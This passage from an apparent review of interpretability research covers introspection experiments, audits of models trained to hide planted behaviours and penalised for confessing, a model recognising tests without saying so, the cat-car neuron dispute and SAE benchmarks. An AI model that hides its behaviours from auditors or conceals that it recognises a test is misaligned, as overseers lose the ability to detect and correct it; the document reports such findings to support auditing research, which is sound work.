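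A model may also detect that something is unusual without having access to what it is. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen3 235B named the right concept in at most 13.9% of its answers at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even the correct names come from ordinary steering, because adding a direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content when the model chose from a list of nine concepts. Its intermediate activations indicated "programming" almost every time the researchers injected it, but never "cats" or "bread".

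Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the anomaly explanation with a third kind of trial. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, and left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often called this an injected thought too. Even when given the option to answer that someone had manipulated the text, the models failed to distinguish these trials from ones with altered activations. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long could also pass the original test.

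Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task that a model cannot solve just by tending to say yes. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the model's first output token, so no other model had to judge it.

| Model | Right position | Right answer of "none" |
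|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and random directions of the same size did worse. These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and results varied widely among them. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama answered "none" on only 13.3% of trials without an injection. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

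Zou and colleagues then found that one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a position, and that one or two later heads affect which position it reports. When they redirected the later heads to another position, the model tended to name that position, though less consistently in Gemma. This is much better evidence than the answers alone, because it traces how the injected state leads to the report.

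The two groups disagree about whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues count it if the report depends on the internal change in the right way, while Singh and colleagues require the model to represent facts about its own representations. The dispute matters less than it seems for validating features, because a researcher who wants to know whether a latent stands for bread or for baking needs accurate reports of content, and the models are worst at reporting content.

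A model's failure to report a state is also weak evidence that the state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still read at the point where the answer formed. The model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Yet researchers could train it to name the state without error. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) likewise describes training that took a 7-billion-parameter model from detecting 1.2% of injections to detecting them reliably. These results show that a network can learn to report a planted state, but not that it could do so before training.

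In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeats many of these experiments, calls the results "fairly messy", and concludes that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are commercial models, which outside researchers cannot test in this way. Shiller argues that the companies therefore have to show their models differ from the open ones.

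### Whether the results transfer

The objection that planted features are unusually easy to find has some direct support. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of its activations. Behaviours that develop over the whole of training may leave no such trace. Their own results also depended on how they had planted the behaviour, even though the base model and the 14 behaviours were the same throughout. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents and on imitating evasive answers, and in 22.2% on the hardest, models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the success rate in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made investigators slightly less successful on models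 penalised for confessing. If results don't transfer from one way of planting a behaviour to another, there is little reason to expect the same success rates for behaviours that nobody planted.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, though. The researchers trained these models to hide what they do, while an ordinary model may have no tendency to hide an unusual behaviour. A low score on the hardest models might therefore underestimate performance on some natural behaviours.

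Concept injection, like extreme steering, may put a model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of naturally arising patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report its other internal representations. Injected directions also usually come from single words, so they may resemble the more reportable patterns. If they do, a model's success in reporting an injected concept such as "bread" would be weak evidence that it can report, for example, how it adds two numbers.

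The most encouraging evidence comes from a tool that researchers have tried on models with and without a known answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. AI investigators given these descriptions beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. The researchers also used the descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the activations indicated that the model had recognised a test without saying so, and supported these findings with independent methods. The tool therefore seems useful even where the answer isn't known. But a few confirmed cases are not enough to estimate how often it misses something or describes something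 that isn't there, because such errors could be counted only in the deliberately misaligned model.

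## The dispute over the neuron that responds to cats and cars

When a network learns a feature in ordinary training, researchers have no planted answer to check their claims against, and they can overturn even a famous claim years later. In 2020, a group at OpenAI described a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which became a standard example of why single neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, a member of that group argued that the group had misread the neuron.

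### Cats, cars and dogs

The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied this network neuron by neuron. The researchers collected the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly and also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron more active, so the method gives causal evidence about what the neuron responds to.

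One neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a common feature because the generated images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Neurons like this make circuits hard to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't examine separately.

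A circuit elsewhere in InceptionV1 suggested why a network would combine cats with cars. The network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread into a set of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a way to use fewer neurons, and called it superposition. The dog neurons could also represent cars, and a later neuron could recover "car" from their combined activity.

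For example, suppose there are four dog neurons, one for each of four breeds. A dog activates one of them at 1, while a car activates all four at 0.5. A later neuron adds up the four activations, subtracts 1.5 and turns negative results into zero. A dog gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0, and a car gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The later neuron therefore detects cars, even though the previous layer has no car neuron. The space-saving explanation needs a later neuron of this kind, because otherwise the network could not use what it stored.

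Both examples became standard evidence for superposition, and SAEs became the usual way to address it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used the cat-car neuron to introduce superposition to general readers, explaining that a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron held only one.

### Seven lines of evidence for curve detectors

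Olah and colleagues used seven lines of evidence to make a much stronger case for some neurons in layer 3b of the same network. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

1. *Feature visualisation.* Images generated to activate the neurons reliably show curves.
2. *Photographs.* The images that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect or slightly rotated curves.
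3. *Synthetic images.* The neurons respond to drawn curves near the right orientation on a range of backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. *Rotation.* When researchers rotate a photograph that activates one neuron, its activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active.
5. *Inputs.* The weights leading into the neurons spell out a way to detect curves, with strong positive weights laid out along the curve.
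6. *Outputs.* The later neurons that use them respond to circles, spirals and other things made of curves.
7. *Reconstruction.* The researchers set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original neurons.

These tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is convergence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. A flaw in feature visualisation, for example, would not affect the reading of the weights. Reconstruction is the most demanding of the seven, because a neuron built from an explanation that left out something important would probably behave differently from the original.

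Olah and colleagues acknowledged that, even after seven tests, the neurons might have a rare second trigger. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, looked for one by classifying images at different levels of activation, and concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find more curve features in the network, which showed that the curve neurons were not a complete list. The SAEs also split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

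*Zoom In* relied on feature visualisation to rule out the possibility that the cat-car neuron responds to a feature cats and cars share. If that method was misleading, the conclusion had little else to support it.

### The rereading

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that the neuron that responds to cats and cars was misleading. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay informal and its main idea a working hypothesis.

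On the new reading, the cat-car neuron responds to a pointed V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, says that fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how the older pictures could have misled people. Cats and dogs are so common in the training photographs that a program searching for the highest activation tends to drift towards whiskers and fur, even when the neuron detects something else. Cammarata's newer method keeps the search close to the activations that real images produce, and also searches for what lowers a neuron's activation most.

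The responses to flames and water jets are good evidence that the neuron detects a V shape, because a neuron for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to either. But "V" is a very broad label, and a determined observer can find one in many photographs. The V explanation would also have to account for the response to cat legs.

According to 高, Cammarata used AI agents to trace and ablate the dog neurons' circuit, and concluded that the neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. A car seen from the front fits that description as well as a dog does. Cammarata's main argument, though, is that "nothing reads that combination", so the circuit has no equivalent of the later neuron in the example above. The 2020 group showed no other circuit of this kind, according to Cammarata, who has never seen another and knows of nobody who has published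 one.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, meaning that a neuron starts with one job and then takes on related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. The weakness of this idea is that a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things after the fact. Researchers could test it by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the new jobs appear in the order the explanation requires. Cammarata reports having watched neurons develop during training and says the pattern held everywhere.

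### Retraining and squeezing the network

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Superposition would explain this by the layer having too few neurons for its features. Cammarata instead attributes it to the network's design, and trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture. In its last layer, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, whose residual connections let a signal skip past a layer. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the small versions a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons responded to different kinds.

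If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. They did not, which is a real problem for superposition as an explanation of vision networks. The result explains less about the original InceptionV1, because a better-designed network may learn different features.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with layer 3b cut from 480 neurons to 10. This layer has no residual connection, so information cannot bypass it. According to 高, the ten neurons became broader versions of the original ones, whereas superposition predicts that they would mix unrelated things. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing about ten separate curve detectors.

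This test may be easy to pass in layer 3b, however. In the toy models of superposition described earlier, features shared space only when they were rare enough, and curves are among the most common things in photographs. Squeezing a later layer, where features are as rare as a single breed of dog, would be a harder test of Cammarata's explanation.

### What the 90% counts

The essay's best-known number comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles do mainly one job, though many also have minor, related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

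A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Here h is the vector that the neuron receives, g and u are its two lists of input weights, and w is a fixed output vector. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · h decides the sign of a. A positive activation adds w, and a negative one subtracts it. The two poles can therefore have different jobs, and an audit of poles counts them separately.

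Therefore, even if 90% of poles have one main job, it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons do. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Some of those neurons would still do two unrelated things, one at each pole.

Cammarata also explains that the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. One neuron activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. A high threshold excludes the weaker activations, so the neuron counts as responding to one subject rather than several related ones.

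Which activations count also depends on whether the threshold is a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's maximum. Suppose two neurons both peak at 10, but the first is nearly always inactive and the second is often active. The 97th percentile might be 0.2 for the first and 6 for the second, so a threshold set there would include some very weak activations of the first. A threshold of half the maximum would be 5 for both. Cammarata is somewhat against imposing one standard on all neurons.

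Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as one thing, since two closely related idioms in different languages could be one job or two. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where "boat" was the next word, a connection Cammarata's tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little compared with why things share a neuron. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at high activations, but those samples were small.

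DeepTech深科技 points out that the 90% comes from different models, tools and standards than Cammarata's figure of 1.7% for GPT-2 XL in 2023 or the median rating of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave neurons in their small model, so the gap doesn't measure progress in any one of the three. Random directions in the same network would be a better comparison. In BERT, annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. A judge inclined to find one main job might also find one in random directions of Qwen3-32B.

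Some of Cammarata's evidence doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which things belong together. In one test, an AI agent saw only a neuron's description, not its activations, and wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and similar texts that should not. Across 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. The 76% covers only the descriptions that could be evaluated, so the share for all 200 neurons may be lower. The test resembles Huang and colleagues' test for false positives, in which the best GPT-2 XL descriptions had a precision of 0.64.

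### Removing the weak activations

A companion study with more measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

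So the weak activations, which make neurons look messiest, contribute little to the model's predictions on average. This gives some support to Cammarata's practice of judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. But an average can hide a large effect on a few tokens. If the whole increase in loss fell on 5% of the tokens, and their loss was average to begin with, it would rise by 58%.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, based on which earlier components caused them and which later ones used them. They call each group a mode. They also ran baselines with random directions. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is more moderate than the title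 of Cammarata's essay.

Descriptions written by AI agents did well in two further tests. In one, a judge that read a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy because it rarely contains near misses, such as "coffin" for "coffee". And if a neuron is rarely active, most of the judge's predictions of activity can still be wrong in ordinary use, even at 95% accuracy.

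In the other test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Using these predictions undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that can be restored, a score of 73% means the predictions restore about 0.058, or 58% of the full damage. The result applies only to high activations. Still, this measure is more useful than a correlation with the recorded activations, because it gives the most weight to errors that affect the model's output.

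### What a neuron adds to the output

*Zoom In* described the cat-car neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what each neuron contributes to a language model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so they interpreted that vector and tested their interpretation by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

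They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the output toward "John" in two very different prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. A researcher who read only the activating texts could easily have classified this neuron, like the cat-car neuron, as a mixture of unrelated things, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

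The 1% figure covers only neurons that contribute two concepts at the same time, so it excludes a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts at different times. It is therefore a narrower result than Cammarata's 90%, though a neuron's fixed output vector limits how different its contributions can be.

### The same measurement on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The study looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%.

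In Gemma 3, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the other three dense families. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about twenty times as many on each token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
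| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Whether larger models are cleaner therefore depends on the measure. The share describes how selective the network is, while the count is closer to how much work it would take a researcher to explain a prediction in full. Part of the increase may come from the budget, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes 2.9% of that loss a stricter limit.

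inneratom-ai also recalculated the original result. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting that one too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

Some of the apparent selectivity in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. If the router sends an expert only text about chemistry, the expert's neurons will look specialised regardless of how they work. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the result may differ because that model's router depends much less on what the token is.

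### Objections

Other researchers responded within days of the essay, in remarks reported by MIT Technology Review and summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

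These remarks predate the November studies, which "a hunch" describes less well. Hilton's objection holds up better, because a description of every neuron would still not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token. Someone could therefore understand 90% of the poles and very little of the model. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that some readers took the claims too far and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

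*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects to the choice of text. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on familiar text may fail on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The choice of text affected the description of BERT's neuron 221, which seemed to be about songs until researchers looked beyond Quora.

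### Facts, definitions and the choice of unit

Some of this disagreement is factual, and an experiment could settle it. For the cat-car neuron, researchers need images on which the two readings make different predictions.

| Test image | If the neuron detects a V shape | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| A drawn V with no object | Active | Inactive |
| A cat's eyes and whiskers in a round outline | Inactive | Active |
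| A car front with rounded edges | Inactive | Active |
| Cat legs that form no V | Inactive | Active |

The neuron could also respond weakly to a plain V and more strongly to one with whiskers. The interpretation would then need revising, but researchers couldn't discover this from photographs of foxes and flames.

Activation patching could test the car-dog circuit. A researcher would run the network on a car seen from the front, then replace the activations of the dog neurons with those from another symmetrical object facing the camera, such as a wardrobe. The network should become worse at recognising the car if those neurons store "car", but the replacement should make little difference if they register only that something faces the camera. Checking the weights of later neurons would show whether any of them picks out the combination of activations that represents a car, as superposition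 requires.

Hilton's point suggests a harder experiment, in which researchers simulate all the neurons from their descriptions at once and measure how well the model still works. Simulating neurons well one at a time doesn't guarantee that simulating them all together will work. If each of ten successive steps preserved 73% of what mattered, and the losses compounded, only about 4% would be left.

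Other parts of the dispute come from definitions. The John neuron has two jobs if "job" means a kind of text that activates it, but only one if "job" means what it adds to the output. No experiment can show which meaning is right. Researchers can still fix a definition and a threshold in advance, then have several raters apply them without knowing whether each item is a neuron, an SAE latent or a random direction. If neurons do no better than random directions, the 90% figure is uninteresting under that definition. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

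The two sides still differ over which unit to study, but they may disagree less than it seems. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained language model working near its full capacity probably uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. All the layers share one residual stream, but each has its own neurons, so the stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and the 32 layers have 458,752 neurons between them. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. As further evidence, Linsefors cites a method for splitting up a network's weights that yielded fewer active components than there are neurons.

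If Linsefors is right, researchers need SAEs or something like them to read the residual stream, even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Reports still conflict on whether neurons or SAE features are the better unit where both apply. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that SAEs made some neurons easier to interpret, whereas 高 reports that Cammarata found SAE features several times broader than the original neurons. Measuring neurons and SAE features on the same layer, with the same images and the same definition of breadth, would resolve the conflict.

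For language models, the fairest comparison would give each method the same number of units and test which set of descriptions better predicts the effects of new interventions. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, so neurons are serious candidates. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without further training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

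## Shared definitions, benchmarks and reporting standards

Another laboratory checking the claim that about 90% of neuron poles do one main job would need a definition of "job", a procedure for collecting and judging texts, a threshold below which activations don't count, and the model itself. Two laboratories that use different definitions, procedures or thresholds can get different percentages from the same neurons without either making a mistake. The model, Qwen3-32B, is open to anyone, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) examines how restricted access to models limits what scientists can infer, including about the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

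### The word "mechanistic"

Researchers who define a term differently can appear to disagree when they don't. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest covers only research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output. A looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The third refers to the work of one community, which formed around AI safety, and the fourth to all research on interpreting AI.

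Suppose a group trains probes for parts of speech without intervening on the model. The study is mechanistic if "mechanistic" covers any work on a model's internals, but not if it requires causal evidence. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the study is mechanistic while agreeing on its methods and results.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. That distinction held in computer vision, but when the new community turned to language models, an older community had already been studying their internals for years, often with the same methods. The newer group published mainly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, so each group missed much of the other's work, and members of the older group complained that the newer one was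 reinventing probing. The labels also became hard to apply consistently. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

Researchers trying to settle the definition of mechanistic interpretability have proposed several different ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. Williams and colleagues require a search for causal mechanisms, as philosophers of science use the term, and would include older work that fits. Other researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, which Saphra and Wiegreffe point out would exclude most of the field's early work. Readers can work with any of these definitions if researchers state which one they are using.

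The same goes for the four meanings of "feature" and the six levels of claim described earlier. Joshi and colleagues found 99 claims that could be read as going further than the methods behind them, and the annotators noted an explicit hedge for only three. Papers may hedge more often than that, because the annotators had no separate box for recording hedges. But people who read only the abstract will miss any hedge that appears later in the paper.

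### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words, on the premise that people and networks divide up the world differently. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, reminds them that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has found yet. Some machine concepts may have no human name. In one earlier study, researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

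The new word is an actual entry in the model's vocabulary. Call it W.

1. The researcher adds W to the vocabulary and gives it a starting vector, like the one the model has for every other token.
2. The researcher collects requests that end with a phrase such as "Give me a W answer". Each comes with one response that shows the concept and one that does not.
3. Training adjusts the vector for W until the model favours the responses that show the concept. Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when W is absent.

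Most of the first tests taught the model a human concept, such as length or variety, but one started from the model's own scores. Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma score its responses and trained a word, W, on the best and worst of them. When they asked for "extremely W" responses, the scores averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not W" responses. The difference is small, but Gemma gives nearly everything a 4.

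A follow-up, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary responses and training examples that the word closes:

score = (value with the word − ordinary value) / (value in training examples − ordinary value)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training examples 1.2, so a score of 98% means answers of about two sentences.

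The researchers also asked the model to describe what each word meant. They tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

| Concept | New word | Model's description of it | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
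| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could follow the word for frequent use of "like" but described it badly, so a model's own account of a concept needs testing too. Gemma also offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. The prompt "Give me a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would read that prompt as a request to be brief, so a human rater would probably have rejected "lack" as a label for this concept, although it partly works.

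The proposal does not fully escape human categories. To make the training examples for the seven concepts, the researchers asked a language model in English for short answers, flattery and so on, so the examples reflected human categories whatever the new word was called. The word trained on Gemma's own scores avoids some of this, but the researchers still had to decide that response quality was worth naming. W is also an input, not an internal feature. Training finds a vector that produces the behaviour without showing which directions in later layers are responsible. Some of the trained vectors were also unusually long, so they may have put the model in an unnatural state, as extreme steering does.

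### Neuronpedia and SAEBench

Researchers can also share the latents and the tests. Because Neuronpedia publishes latents and their descriptions, Ronge and colleagues could show that "references to coffee" was a poor label. The site stores scores for some descriptions, but these are the detection and fuzzing scores discussed earlier and have the same weaknesses. Errors in the descriptions can carry over into other work, as they did in *AxBench*.

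The site also hosts results from *SAEBench*, which scores whole SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds for it and scored them on eight metrics.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description which passages activate a latent |
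| Sparse probing | Whether a probe that reads only a few latents can detect a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent misses cases of its concept that other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether researchers can change one fact about a city without changing others |
| Unlearning | Whether researchers can suppress knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating latents for gender corrects a profession probe that relies on gender |
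| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one profession harms only the probe for that profession |

The scales need some care. Loss recovered compares the SAE with the drastic alternative of setting the whole activation vector to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zeros − ordinary loss)

If a model's loss is 2 ordinarily, 2.2 with the SAE and 12 with the activations replaced by zeros, the score is 9.8/10, or 98%. The score is this high even though the SAE raises the model's loss by 10%.

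No kind of SAE did best on every metric. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents in a hierarchy, did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed activations less well than some others. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but they made absorption worse for most kinds of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

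### Whether the metrics agree

Metrics that measure different things may reasonably disagree. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* recommends working out how the properties to be measured should relate to each other before building a benchmark. Without such a plan, it is hard to know which disagreements matter. But two versions of the same metric should roughly agree, and a better SAE should not get a worse score.

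Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, tested six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* When the SAEs were very different, the metrics ranked them in somewhat similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. When the SAEs differed in a single setting, the metrics hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.08. Even two versions of the same metric, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4. Researchers usually need to compare similar SAEs, because most proposed improvements are small.

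Some of the disagreement is noise. Chanin scored the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) five times with different random seeds. Its score on targeted probe perturbation with 50 ablated latents averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a researcher could trust a single comparison. On a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

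A metric can also be stable but wrong. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, and added an ideal SAE built with the correct directions and activations. With ten ablated latents, SCR ranked the ideal SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500, its scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma 2 2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell during training. Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the concepts involved features that the SAE had room to learn.

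Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did well on both, although they also led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features because both require real language.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares different methods on four tasks and five models. In one track, each method identifies the components and connections that matter most for a task, and it scores higher if small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. In the other track, each method locates a variable, such as which of two names comes first. The benchmark then changes that variable in the activations and measures whether the model's behaviour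 changes as expected.

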